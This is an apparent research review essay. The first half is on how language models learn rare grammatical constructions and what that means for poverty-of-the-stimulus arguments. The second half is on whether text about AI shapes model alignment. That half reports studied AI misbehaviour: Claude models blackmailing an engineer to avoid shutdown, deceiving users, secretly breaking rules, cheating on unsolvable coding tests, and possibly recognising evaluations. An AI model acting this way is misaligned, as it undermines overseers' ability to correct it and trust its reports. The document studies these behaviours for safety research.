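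The test had 2,027 sentences containing the construction. People had rated all of them above 7 on a ten-point acceptability scale, and none of the test phrases occurred in the training text. Each sentence had four corrupted versions. For "a beautiful five days", they would be "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". A model passed an item only if it scored the correct phrase above all four. If each comparison were a coin toss, it would pass 6.25% of items.

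The score is the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR. For a phrase *C* with |*C*| tokens,

SLOR(*C*) = (1 / |*C*|) × ln [ *p*ₘ(*C* | preceding words) / *p*ᵤ(*C*) ]

Here *p*ₘ is the probability the language model gives the phrase, and *p*ᵤ is the probability it would have if tokens appeared at random, each at its overall frequency in the training text. If a four-token phrase has a *p*ₘ of e⁻²⁰ and a *p*ᵤ of e⁻³², its SLOR is (32 − 20)/4 = 3.

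Plain probability would be misleading here. It is low for any phrase with rare words, and it usually falls as a phrase gets longer, which would favour corrupted phrases with a word missing. Deleting text from the corpus also changes how often individual words occur, so a phrase could become less probable simply because "whopping" had become rarer. Misra and Mahowald therefore calculated *p*ᵤ separately for each version of the corpus. The correction makes no difference when a corrupted phrase has the same words in another order, because both phrases then have the same length and the same *p*ᵤ.

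Models trained on the complete corpus passed about 70% of the items, and models trained without the 2,448 instances passed 47%. GPT-2 XL passed 78% and the much larger Llama-2-7B passed 83%, though these two were scored on probability without adjusting for word frequency, since the word frequencies of their training texts were unavailable.

Chance, at 6.25%, is a poor baseline for the 47% score. Simple models that predict each token from counts of the one or three tokens before it passed none of the items, so the results of the four comparisons are clearly not random. Misra and Mahowald's better baseline is a construction that the rest of English does nothing to support. They replaced the 2,448 phrases with the same words in a scrambled order, either "a ninety whopping pages" or "ninety whopping a pages", and built matching tests for each. Models that had read phrases like "ninety whopping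 a pages" throughout training passed only 37% of the items on that order, but about 43% of the items on the real construction, which they had never seen. Thousands of direct examples of the scrambled order therefore taught these models less about it than the rest of English taught them about the real construction.

The search may also have missed some instances, and these leftovers could explain the 47%. If it found 17 of every 18, it missed roughly 140. To test whether so few could matter, the researchers replaced 300 real instances in the corpus with scrambled ones. If a few hundred instances were enough to teach a construction, accuracy on the scrambled order should have risen, but it hardly changed. This suggests that the leftovers don't explain the 47%, but it doesn't rule them out. The researchers also found that models learn scrambled orders less readily than the real one, so 300 real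 instances might teach more than 300 scrambled ones.

The models also learned some of the limits on the construction. Even with no known examples of it in training, they favoured phrases whose adjective describes a quantity, such as "mere" or "hefty", over phrases like "a blue five pencils", as people do.

### What teaches the missing construction

If the construction itself was absent, something else in the corpus must have taught it. Misra and Mahowald tested four candidates by deleting each of them along with the construction:

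| What they deleted | Example | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Any determiner with adjective, numeral and noun | "the usual forty dollars fine" | 15,781 |
| "A few", "a couple" and similar, with a plural noun | "a few plums" | 55,373 |
| The previous group plus amounts treated as singular | "6 months is a long time" | 62,744 |
| Surplus adjectives after "a" or "an" | balances adjectives and numerals | 571,874 |

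The last row tests whether the model prefers "a beautiful five days" to "a five beautiful days" simply because adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 14.6 times as often as numerals do in the corpus. The researchers deleted enough of the adjective cases to make the two equally common. As a control, they deleted the same amount of text at random, leaving all four candidates in place.

Deleting phrases like "the usual forty dollars fine" had almost no effect, even though they look most like the missing construction. Deleting phrases like "a few plums" and "6 months is a long time" lowered the scores substantially. Misra and Mahowald report that removing phrases that treat an amount as a single thing made unseen instances 36.5% less likely on average. Balancing adjectives and numerals also lowered the scores, but it did the same in a model that only counts short word sequences, so this part of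 the learning may be quite superficial. The other deletions had almost no effect on the counting model. Random deletion did less damage than these deletions, so losing text in general can't explain the result.

This supports the idea that a model can learn to put "a" before a plural amount from common phrases like "a few plums" and extend the pattern to rare ones like "a beautiful five days", even though the two phrases share few words. Deleting related constructions mattered much less when the models had also read real instances of the rare one.

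In a final experiment, the researchers split the real instances into two halves of 1,224. One half had more varied words in the open positions, and the other had more repeated phrases, such as "a great many things". Models trained on the varied half gave higher scores to new instances. This held for variety in adjectives, in nouns and in all positions together, but not in numerals alone. Similarly, Mun and colleagues' models learned most about invented categories from a mixture of statements.

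All of this concerns the form of the phrase. Misra and Mahowald did not test whether the models could interpret it.

### The objection that frequency always matters

In Misra and Mahowald's study, deleting phrases like "a few plums" mattered, but deleting phrases like "the usual forty dollars fine" did not. A pure frequency account doesn't predict this difference. The unequal effects therefore answer, for this study, the objection that these experiments were bound to work and show nothing about grammar. That objection rests on the fact that next-token prediction makes a model sensitive to frequency, so changing the frequencies changes its behaviour.

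The objection has more force when researchers change the frequency of the forms they test, as *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* does in its fine-tuning experiment on statistical preemption. The unequal effects of tripling the conventional form and tripling the unconventional one (+0.73 and −0.29) are already evidence against the sceptic's view. The score behind these figures is the surprisal of the unconventional form minus that of the conventional one, in bits per word, where a word's surprisal is −log₂ of its probability.

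The score started at about 0.93 in both conditions, and zero would mean no preference, so a lack of room to fall doesn't explain the imbalance. Two other results count against the crude version of the objection. The score barely changed for verbs outside the fine-tuning data (+0.02), and the size of the change correlated more strongly with the balance between the two forms (0.84) than with raw frequency (0.41).

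The study also compares preemption with its main rival explanation, entrenchment, which holds that a verb resists new patterns simply because people have heard it so often. It uses 20 verbs with one established alternative and 20 without, matched for overall frequency. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the average score was 2.36 for verbs with an alternative and 0.91 for verbs without one, whereas entrenchment predicts no such gap. The scores for individual verbs also correlated at 0.79 with people's judgements of 80 verbs.

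So changes in frequency do not always have the expected effect, contrary to the sceptic's claim. But the imbalance alone does not establish preemption because, as the researchers concede, GPT-2 had already been trained on far more of the conventional forms before fine-tuning. Adding more of them reinforced an existing pattern that the unconventional forms had to overcome. Training a model from scratch on equal numbers of both forms, then fine-tuning separate copies on each form, would distinguish preemption from the effect of this earlier training.

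### Four rules that children learn early

"A beautiful five days" is a useful test case, but the debate about innate grammar has mostly used other examples. The central argument, known as the poverty of the stimulus, is that the sentences a child hears fit many possible rules, including wrong ones, yet children arrive at the right rule quickly and without much correction. A general-purpose learner would have no evident way of choosing the right rule, so on this argument children must have inborn biases specific to language.

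Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, built a benchmark, POSH-Bench, from four standard examples:

- **Yes/no questions.** "The boy who is in the corner is smiling" becomes "Is the boy who is in the corner smiling?" The child must move the "is" of the main clause, which isn't the first one in the sentence.
- **Islands.** English does not allow questions to reach into certain clauses, as in "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?"
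- **Binding.** In "The boy said the girl likes herself", the reflexive has to refer to the girl, so "himself" would be wrong.
- **"Wanna".** "When do you wanna laugh?" is fine, but "Who do you wanna laugh?" is not.

The benchmark has 4,500 pairs of sentences in nine subtypes. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so random guessing would score 50% on average. The researchers trained models on 10, 30 and 50 million words, a range based on estimates of what children hear by age five, and added a 100-million-word set. About three-quarters of the text in the three smaller sets is transcribed speech.

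Each of the three smaller sizes had three training conditions. In the first, a program removed every sentence it could identify as direct evidence for the rules on questions or binding. Such sentences were rare. Those for questions, like the one about the boy in the corner, made up 0.22% of the full corpus, and those for binding made up 0.067%. The second condition restored these sentences at their natural rate, and the third used Wikipedia text of the same length. Yang and colleagues trained transformers with three seeds each, along with an older type of neural network and a 5-gram model, which uses counts to predict each token from the four before it.

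They found that transformers trained on 10 million words without the direct evidence scored significantly above chance in all four categories. They conclude that a transformer can learn hierarchical rules from indirect evidence alone. Restoring the direct evidence made no consistent difference. At 50 million words, the binding score was 65.1% without it and 62.1% with it.

The conclusion is too strong for some of the rules. On yes/no questions, the transformer scored 55.7% after 10 million words. The 5-gram model, which cannot represent clauses, scored 60.7% on the same text, and it also did better at 30 and 50 million words. Short word sequences must therefore reveal part of the answer, so the transformer's small advantage over chance is not evidence that it learned the rule. On "wanna" after 10 million words, the two models scored almost the same, at 77.7% and 77.4%. The results on islands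 and binding are better evidence because the transformer clearly beat the 5-gram model there, but even these averages hide failures. At 50 million words, the transformer got 79.9% of the binding pairs right when the rule depended on which noun was in the same clause, and 50.3% when it depended on how the nouns were nested.

Yang and colleagues compared the models with published results for children. In this table, the 10- and 50-million-word models were trained on text with the direct evidence for questions and binding removed, while the 100-million-word model was trained on unfiltered text. Children's ages are in years and months.

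| Rule | Younger children | Older children | 10M words | 50M words | 100M words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands: clauses like "after seeing Jack" | 67% (3) | 78% (4) | 73.5% | 91.3% | 94.3% |
| Islands: complex noun phrases | 55.3% (3–4) | 92.5% (4–5) | 37.4% | 41.6% | 65.4% |
| Yes/no questions | 38% (3;2–4;7) | 80% (4;7–5;11) | 55.7% | 53.8% | 51.9% |
| Binding | 57.5% (4–4;6) | 89.4% (6–6;6) | 52.8% | 65.1% | 73.1% |

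The researchers warn against comparing the figures directly, because the children acted out sentences or produced their own, while the models compared two written sentences. The trends are still informative. Children improve sharply on all four rules within a year or two. The models do well on one kind of island, improve slowly on binding and don't improve at all on yes/no questions, even with ten times as much text. Faulty test items don't explain these results, since GPT-5.4 got more than 90% right in every subtype when asked to pick the grammatical sentence.

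### From models to children

What could any of this show about people? Wilcox and colleagues describe a model's success as an existence proof. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. The model started without the innate constraint that children supposedly have.
2. Its training text gave it no decisive advantage over a child.
3. It learned the rule.
4. So a learner can acquire the rule from such input without that constraint, and the constraint is not necessary for learning it.

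The conclusion is about what is possible, so children might still have the constraint and use it. As Wilcox and colleagues say, a successful model does not prove that children learn without innate biases.

**Did the model start without the constraint?** Nobody programmed a rule about islands into a transformer, but neural networks are not blank slates, as Millière (2024) points out in *Language Models as Models of Language*. Different architectures trained on the same text generalise differently, so each has its own inductive bias, and there is evidence that transformers learn ordinary English more easily than artificial languages with scrambled word order. Researchers can add to this bias by choosing an architecture that has done well on grammar tests. Misra and Mahowald used the architecture that had done best among next-token predictors in the BabyLM contest, where grammar tests formed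 a large part of the evaluation.

Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, presses a related point about a different use of language models. Surprisal theory holds that a word *u* is harder to process the less probable it is in its context *c*. In symbols, the difficulty is

*d*(*u* | *c*) = −*a* ln *q*(*u* | *c*) + *b*(*c*)

where *q* is some language model's probability, *a* is a positive constant and *b* is a baseline for the context. Cotterell shows that if the theory leaves *q* open, it fits almost any data. Take whatever difficulties readers show and define

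*q*(*u* | *c*) = exp(−*d*(*u* | *c*)) / *Z*(*c*)

where *Z*(*c*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives −ln *q* = *d* + ln *Z*, which is the theory's equation with *a* = 1 and *b* = −ln *Z*. Under mild conditions this *q* is a proper language model, so every pattern of difficulty confirms the theory under some model. To make it testable, researchers have to justify their choice of model without using the reading data.

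Cotterell argues that training a model on about as much language as a child encounters is not enough to provide that justification. With so little data, the model's behaviour depends mainly on biases from its architecture, starting weights and training method, and those biases also need to be justified.

This criticism does less damage to the existence proof than to surprisal theory. One successful learner, however researchers found it, is enough to show that a constraint isn't necessary, as long as the learner's biases don't amount to the constraint itself. A general tendency to pick up patterns across a sentence is very different from a rule about islands. But the criticism is serious for anyone who also claims that children learn as the model does. Millière seems right that success under realistic conditions would count against innate knowledge specific to language, but that learners might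 still need substantial biases of a more general kind.

Commercial models clearly do not learn from input like a child's. Llama 3 was trained on as many as 15 trillion tokens, and Wilcox and colleagues add that web text probably includes linguistics articles that discuss these rules and print the key examples. This is why researchers are interested in the BabyLM contest. Millière reports that the best model in the first contest came within about 3% of human performance on a broad grammar test after training on at most 100 million words.

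Even so, a 100-million-word corpus matches the language experience of a 12-year-old, whereas children master the rules in POSH-Bench by about age six. Models also train on the same text repeatedly. Misra and Mahowald's models made up to 20 passes over the corpus, and the BabyLM winner made hundreds, although Wilcox and colleagues found that most of the benefit came within the first 20. Some of the child-like text in POSH-Bench consists of simple stories written by AI, which account for 22 million words in the largest set. The models therefore learned partly from sentences generated by a system trained on far more text than any child encounters.

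Other differences put models at a disadvantage, since models can't see what people are talking about, ask questions or get corrected. Millière argues that such handicaps make a model's success more convincing, because a person without the handicap should be able to learn the same thing. Written text gives models one advantage, because it is already divided into words, while children have to find the words in a stream of sound. Wilcox and colleagues consider this advantage too small to undermine results about syntax. More adult text doesn't always help. Millière cites work by Mueller and Linzen in which pretraining on 5 million words of child-directed speech gave models a stronger preference for hierarchical rules than pretraining on up to a billion words of more complex text.

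The evidence is thinnest on whether a model has learned the rule itself. A model that passes 47% of a demanding test has learned something, but that score is not enough to show that it has learned the rule. The POSH-Bench results give no good reason to think the models learned the rule for yes/no questions. The evidence is better for some islands. Millière cites a study by Wilcox and colleagues in which models trained on as few as 90 million words learned most of the island restrictions tested.

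The argument therefore has to be made separately for each rule. It is good evidence against the claim, defended by some linguists, that grammar can't in principle be learned from examples. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that children need help with particular rules, given the input they receive. The psychologist Steven Piantadosi has written that large language models undermine "virtually every strong claim for the innateness of language". Millière says it is somewhat premature to conclude that they refute Chomsky's approach, and the later POSH-Bench results support his view.

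### When a model fails

Reading the failures as evidence for innate grammar would be just as hasty. A model may fail because it lacks an innate constraint, because it has never seen the things that sentences describe, because it is too small, or because the test is bad. Millière reports that Yedetore and colleagues trained two kinds of network on 9.6 million words of child-directed speech, and neither learned the rule for yes/no questions. The networks tended to rely on word order or on particular words. This fits the POSH-Bench result, and two failures on the same rule are stronger evidence than one, but both involve small networks that learned from text alone.

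In *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, Cacioli (2026) trained small transformers on invented sentences in which every object with the same name had the same shape, while colour and texture varied. Children who learn names like this come to expect that the next new name will also go with a shape. Across 120 runs, the models were perfect on the trained nouns and near chance, at 50 to 52%, on new ones. The low score reflects the test more than the models. The main test gave them a noun they had never seen and asked which of two shapes went with it, but nothing in the training text or the question connected the noun to either shape, so a child couldn't have answered it either. Cacioli also found that the network could barely distinguish the new nouns from one another, because training had never adjusted the numbers that represent them. In a fairer follow-up, the models first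 read one sentence about the new object. Their answers improved, but they improved just as much for a different new noun, so the sentence had taught them nothing about that object. The follow-up is evidence of a limitation, though only in very small models trained on very repetitive text.

Researchers can learn more from a model's failures by adding what they think is missing. McCoy and Griffiths, whose work Millière describes, trained a network to take on the biases of a statistical model that learns formal languages from few examples. The network then learned some English syntax from child-directed speech better than standard networks did. Yang and colleagues tested three additions to transformers trained on 10 million words. They trained some models first on an artificial language of nested brackets. In others, they steered attention, the part of the network that combines information from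 different words, towards the grammatical structure of each sentence. The third addition made models favour nearby words early in training, to imitate a young child's limited memory. The structural steering and the memory limit improved scores on general grammar tests, but gains on POSH-Bench were small and uneven. Structural steering helped with questions and binding, and the brackets combined with the memory limit helped with islands, but no version consistently closed the gap with children.

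## Does what a model reads about AI shape how it behaves?

If a model can learn a grammatical pattern from text that never contains it, it may also learn things nobody meant to teach. One worry is that it will learn how to behave from text about AI. In science fiction, news stories and technical papers on AI risk, AI systems often lie, seize power or resist being switched off. A language model learns to predict this text like any other. When developers later tell it that it is an AI assistant, the most probable continuation may be to act as the AIs in that text did.

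The hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment is that a model that reads about badly behaved AI comes to expect such behaviour from an AI, and then behaves that way itself. A misaligned AI acts against the intentions of the people who build and use it. For the hypothesis to hold, reading must first change what the model predicts an AI will do, and that prediction must still affect the model's behaviour after post-training. Researchers can test the first condition on a base model, but the second requires tests on the finished assistant.

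### Four versions of one model

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters. Each had about 500 billion tokens of pretraining on web text and 50 billion of midtraining. The first model's training data kept whatever the web contained about AI.

For the second model, a program removed text about AI by deleting any document that contained a term such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "LLM", or that paired a word like "robot" with one like "kills" or "dangerous". This removed 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data, which the researchers replaced by repeating other documents.

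The last two models were trained on the web text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of their training data. One model's documents described AIs that behaved well in high-stakes situations, and the other's described AIs that behaved badly. Both sets were written as news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and film plots, and explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

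The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from texts on AI safety. The synthetic documents were based on 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503, drawn from a textbook, had no matching documents. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

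| Text about AI in the training data | Questions with related documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Left in | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Left in, misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Left in, aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The cleanest comparison is between the last two rows. Those models received the same amount of added text, in the same formats and covering the same situations. The main difference was what the AI in the text chose to do. Their scores differ by 42 percentage points on the related questions and by 34 on the held-out ones, which is strong evidence for the first step of the hypothesis, at least on questions of this kind.

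The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Adding them throughout training raised the rate by only six points on the related questions and not at all on the held-out ones. But when Tice and colleagues added them only during midtraining, the rates were 67% and 60%, and in a short extra stage after midtraining, 74% and 68%. So descriptions of misaligned AI can strongly affect a base model's answers, even on questions that nobody wrote documents for. It is unclear why ten times as much of the same material had so much less effect when it was spread over the whole of training.

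### Filtering compared with adding data

A developer worried about this effect could remove the bad examples or add good ones. Adding good ones worked much better here. Filtering lowered the rate on related questions from 45% to 31%, while adding aligned examples to unfiltered text lowered it to 9%. Doing both lowered it to 4%, but the extra gain over adding alone disappeared after post-training.

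One likely reason is that the filtered model's training data contained almost nothing about how an AI should act. Tice and colleagues also gave the models a personality test, phrased as questions to an AI, and the filtered model scored higher than the unfiltered one on traits such as psychopathy and narcissism. The researchers think its answers were closer to random because it had learned little about what an AI system would do. The added documents, by contrast, often described an AI that considered the harmful option and rejected it.

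The filtering result is harder to interpret as evidence about web text, because the program's rules removed neutral text along with the hostile portrayals. Common triggers included "machine learning" and "neural networks", and one deleted document was a podcast transcript, mostly an advertisement for a networking course, in which a guest mentioned "genocidal conflict" between humans and a rival species. The drop from 45 to 31% therefore measures the effect of removing text about AI in general, along with some text about software, biology and the military. To show that hostile portrayals are responsible, researchers would need to train another model with only neutral and favourable text about AI filtered out. A control model trained with 9.3% of its documents removed at random would also help.

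### After post-training

All the models then went through the same post-training on 2.15 million example conversations and about 270,000 pairs of better and worse responses. Both sets included safety examples, but these mostly concerned harmful requests from users, whereas the test questions are about deception and power-seeking by the AI itself. The table gives the rates on the related questions, including rates for the models that received their documents late.

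| Documents added | When | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 45% | 35% |
| None, AI text filtered out | | 31% | 31% |
| Misaligned AIs | Throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Misaligned AIs | Midtraining only | 67% | 45% |
| Misaligned AIs | After midtraining | 74% | 46% |
| Aligned AIs | Throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Aligned AIs | Midtraining only | 6% | 24% |
| Aligned AIs | After midtraining | 1% | 15% |

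The aligned examples still helped, though less than before. The model that saw them throughout training chose the misaligned action less than half as often as the unfiltered model.

Surprisingly, the model that had read the misaligned examples throughout training ended at 27%, below the unfiltered model's 35%. It also ended lower on the held-out questions, at 19% against 29%. Taken alone, this contradicts the simple form of the hypothesis, that reading about bad AI makes the finished assistant worse.

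Tice and colleagues suggest that learning early what bad behaviour looks like gives post-training a clearer target to suppress. That may be right, but the models that received the misaligned examples late had also learned what bad behaviour looks like, and they ended with a much higher misalignment rate than the unfiltered model. The explanation would have to depend on how early the examples came or how many there were, and the experiment changed both at once. The early model received 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic text and the late ones 500 million. The early model's misalignment rate had also fallen substantially before post-training, in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of misaligned documents in its data had not changed. The researchers have no explanation for this.

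### What the questions measure

The researchers presented every question with its two options in both orders, so a model that always picks the first option scores 50%, the same as one that guesses. The scores of 45 and 51% are close to that level, so they may reflect weak or inconsistent preferences more than an expectation that AIs behave badly. Of the base models, the unfiltered one also had the strongest tendency to choose by position, which pulls its score towards 50%. This tendency looks too small to explain the whole gap between 45 and 31%. For most wordings, the models picked the first option 40 to 60% of the time. If a model chooses by position in a fifth of cases and otherwise picks the misaligned action 31% of the time, its score is

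0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 31% ≈ 35%

Neither guessing nor position can explain the scores of 67% and 74%, so the late-addition models are the best evidence that bad examples have an effect.

A second problem is that the documents were based on the questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind for every related question. The held-out questions are a fairer test, but the same model wrote them in the same format about similar dangers. Tice and colleagues also tried less closely matched material. They rewrote public-domain novels so that, for example, Huckleberry Finn had a loyal AI companion, and added about 880 million tokens of these stories to midtraining. The stories helped far less than the matched documents, and the researchers acknowledge that the similarity between documents and questions may be the main reason for their large effects. But stories also contain a lot of plot and scenery,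 so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of similarity.

The published error margins, mostly one or two points, show how scores varied over eight versions of the prompt. They don't measure how much scores would vary between training runs of the same model, because the researchers trained each model only once, at a cost of about $35,000. The unfiltered model's pretraining also came from an earlier project, and the models with added documents were trained on their text in a different order. These limitations don't cast doubt on the gap between 51% and 9%, but they make the six-point rise from 45% to 51%, and perhaps the puzzling fall to 27%, less certain.

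Some evidence suggests that the questions measure what they are supposed to. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. The models also scored much worse after fine-tuning on harmful advice, which is known to make models misbehave more broadly. But GPT-5.2's results also show that the good answer is easy to recognize. A low score means that the model gives the answer expected of a good AI when asked directly, but it is weak evidence about what the model would do in the middle of a long task, where nobody has laid out the options. Tice and colleagues couldn't test this because models of this size can't carry out such tasks.

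### OpenAI's test on a larger model

Tomek Korbak and colleagues studied that question in March 2026, in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* They started from a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about aligned AIs (about 340 million tokens), a second on the same number about misaligned AIs, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason step by step through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question answering. The researchers left out safety training, which could have hidden or amplified the effect of the documents.

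On the original two-option questions, the three models ranked as the hypothesis predicts, with the model trained on text about aligned AIs doing best and the one trained on text about misaligned AIs doing worst. The differences were smaller than in the 6.9-billion-parameter models, and smaller still on the held-out questions. All three models gave mostly aligned answers, which left less room for a difference.

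The pattern did not hold on more realistic tests. Seven of these used chat and measured, for example, whether the model followed OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, whether it deceived users in conversations adapted from real ChatGPT traffic, and whether it would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. On five of the seven, the model trained on aligned documents and the one trained on misaligned documents scored about the same. The first did better on the blackmail test, but the second did better on a test of concern for human well-being.

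OpenAI also tested the models as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Some tests gave the model a chance to break rules secretly. Others used coding problems that could not be solved honestly, so any model that passed must have cheated. The results varied from test to test, and on average the three models did not differ significantly.

This is good evidence that these documents, added at this point in training, do not reliably change behaviour far from the situations they describe, but it is not strong evidence that reading about AI never matters. Each kind of training was run only once, and the post lists other kinds of documents, larger amounts and earlier insertion as still to be tried.

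### The salience explanation

In OpenAI's chat tests, both models trained with extra documents did at least as well as the control model trained without them, and substantially better on two tests. This included the model given documents about misaligned AIs, which should have done worse than the control if the AIs' conduct in the documents were what mattered. The researchers suggest that the documents worked by making misalignment more salient. A model trained on many documents about AIs choosing whether to misbehave, whatever those AIs chose, may recognise such situations more readily, and later training may then teach it good behaviour more efficiently.

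The salience explanation would also account for the strangest result in the earlier study, where the model that read about misaligned AIs throughout training ended up better than the unfiltered one. It doesn't fit the models that received such documents late in training, which should also have benefited but ended up worse. It also can't explain why the two-option results in both studies depended on whether the AIs in the documents behaved well or badly. Salience is therefore at best one of two effects, and the other depends on what the AIs in the documents do.

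Another possibility is that the extra documents taught the models to recognise tests. A model trained on thousands of stories about AIs tempted to deceive their overseers may behave well in a similar test because it recognises the scenario. OpenAI raised this concern but did not measure the effect. The control model is also a weak comparison because it skipped the extra stage instead of training on 340 million tokens about something else.

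### Why the two studies differ

The studies differ in at least five ways:

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | 5.5 billion tokens, or 500 million when added late | 340 million tokens |
| Timing | Throughout, during midtraining or just after it | Between pretraining and post-training |
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | About the size of o4-mini |
| Post-training | Conversations and preference pairs, some on safety | Reasoning, with no safety training |
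| Evaluation | Two-option questions | The same questions, plus chat and agent tests |

Differences in **evaluation** explain much of the apparent conflict. The two studies found effects in the same direction on the questions they shared, and only OpenAI ran the tests on which the effect disappeared. The 6.9-billion-parameter models might also have shown no effect on those tests.

**The amount of text** is a less likely explanation. In the smaller model, 500 million tokens added after midtraining changed the base model's answers more than 5.5 billion tokens spread over the whole of training did. A larger model may still need more text.

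Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) later ran a better test of timing in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They trained models of 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens and inserted short reflections into about 10% of the documents. In these reflections, an assistant commented on the text in the first person according to a written set of values. One model read the reflections throughout pretraining, and another read the same ones only in midtraining. Both then had identical post-training. In moral dilemmas that the training had never targeted, the first model chose the risky action 19 percentage points less often than the second, which did no better than a model without reflections. However, the second was at least as good as the first at resisting attempts to trick it into helping with harmful requests.

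This suggests that OpenAI added its documents too late to affect behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Adding documents late to the 6.9-billion-parameter models did affect answers to held-out questions, but those questions were much more similar to the documents. Unlike stories about AI, the reflections show the assistant itself expressing its values, so the study tests early practice at being a good assistant more than early reading about other AIs.

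**Scale** has had no consistent effect in the studies so far. The advantage of early reflections was only about 4 points in a smaller model trained on less text, which suggests that it grows with scale, though Minder and colleagues increased model size and data together. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) found no such trend in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, a joint paper by members of the original team and OpenAI's team. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents describing AIs that behave badly only in a specially marked mode, then fine-tuned it on harmful advice with the mark present. When tested without the mark, it gave harmful advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a control model not trained on the documents. The result did not hold up reliably in models of 30 and 550 billion parameters, which they attribute to sensitivity to the training settings.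 Telling the model during fine-tuning that it was supposed to give harmful advice worked better than the documents.

Post-training may matter most. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two 32-billion-parameter models on documents explaining how a model should behave and why, including why it should accept being replaced. They then fine-tuned the models on simple conversations that followed the same principles. In agent tests where the model discovers that it may be replaced and could do harm to prevent it, the rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to this reduction. This may explain why the effect did not carry over to agent tests in OpenAI's models, which received documents but no matching conversations. The *Model Spec Midtraining* results are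 averages over four seeds, which makes them some of the most reliable in this area.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that later training can also undo the effect of documents. They invented a world in which an AI assigns trading crews to jobs. Some models read documents about AIs that follow a charter of fair rules, and others read about AIs that choose the cheapest crew. All of them then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which both principles led to the same choice. In tests where the principles conflicted, the model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time. When 164 of the training examples (2%) instead favoured the cheapest crew against the charter, the rate fell to 13%, even though the documents had contained 190 million tokens. The model could still describe the charter, and its answers still stated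 a preference for it.

Reinforcement learning weakened the effect too. When the model answered without reasoning first, the documents raised charter-following by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning but by only 8 after reinforcement learning. When it reasoned first, as OpenAI's models did, reinforcement learning reduced the effect only slightly. Baines and colleagues mostly trained one model per condition, but the 2% result recurred across several model sizes and amounts of text. That result suggests that what a model has read about AI mainly affects behaviour that later training leaves undetermined. If so, a long course of reinforcement learning that happened to reward something else would probably override the effect of 340 million tokens of stories.

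### Stories that did change an agent's behaviour

The best evidence against reading too much into OpenAI's result comes from Anthropic, whose Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) argue that the models' safety training was almost entirely chat, so when they had to act as agents, they drew on what they had learned in pretraining about AIs in dramatic stories. In a related scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if safety training had tied good behaviour to the name Claude.

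The researchers trained models on documents about the principles Claude is meant to follow, along with fictional stories about AIs that live up to them. The stories were not about blackmail or similar temptations. Training on a large set of these documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the improvement persisted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Documents about AI can therefore change an agent's behaviour in situations the documents do not describe. OpenAI's documents did not reliably do this.

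The documents may explain the difference. Anthropic's stories described the AI's reasons and state of mind at length, while OpenAI's documents were built around single decisions. Anthropic's reinforcement learning also rewarded good behaviour, while OpenAI's did not target it. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure which features of the stories matter. The stories' success is also hard to reconcile with the failure of the rewritten novels in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, although that model may have been too weak to apply a story's lesson to a high-stakes decision.

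Anthropic drew a stronger conclusion in public. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company as believing that the original source of the blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The experiments show that good stories reduce blackmail, but they don't establish this claim, because good stories could have that effect whatever the original cause was. The scenario gives the model a goal, a threat to that goal and a way to remove the threat, and a model could learn from stories about people what usually happens next. To test the claim, Anthropic would have to train a model without the hostile portrayals of AI and see whether it still resorts to blackmail. The filtered 6.9-billion-parameter model comes closest to such a test, but it was too small to act as an agent. Anthropic also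 trained no model on stories about badly behaved or neutral AIs, so its experiments can't rule out salience.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A full test would use models large enough to act as agents and four sets of documents. The first set would be about aligned AIs and the second about misaligned AIs. The third would describe the same situations but stop before the AI makes its choice, and the fourth would be unrelated text of the same length. Researchers would add each set either throughout pretraining or only in midtraining, keeping the number of tokens the same, and then post-train one copy of each model with safety data and another without. That makes eight base models and sixteen finished ones, before repeats with new seeds. All of them would take both the two-option questions and the agent tests.

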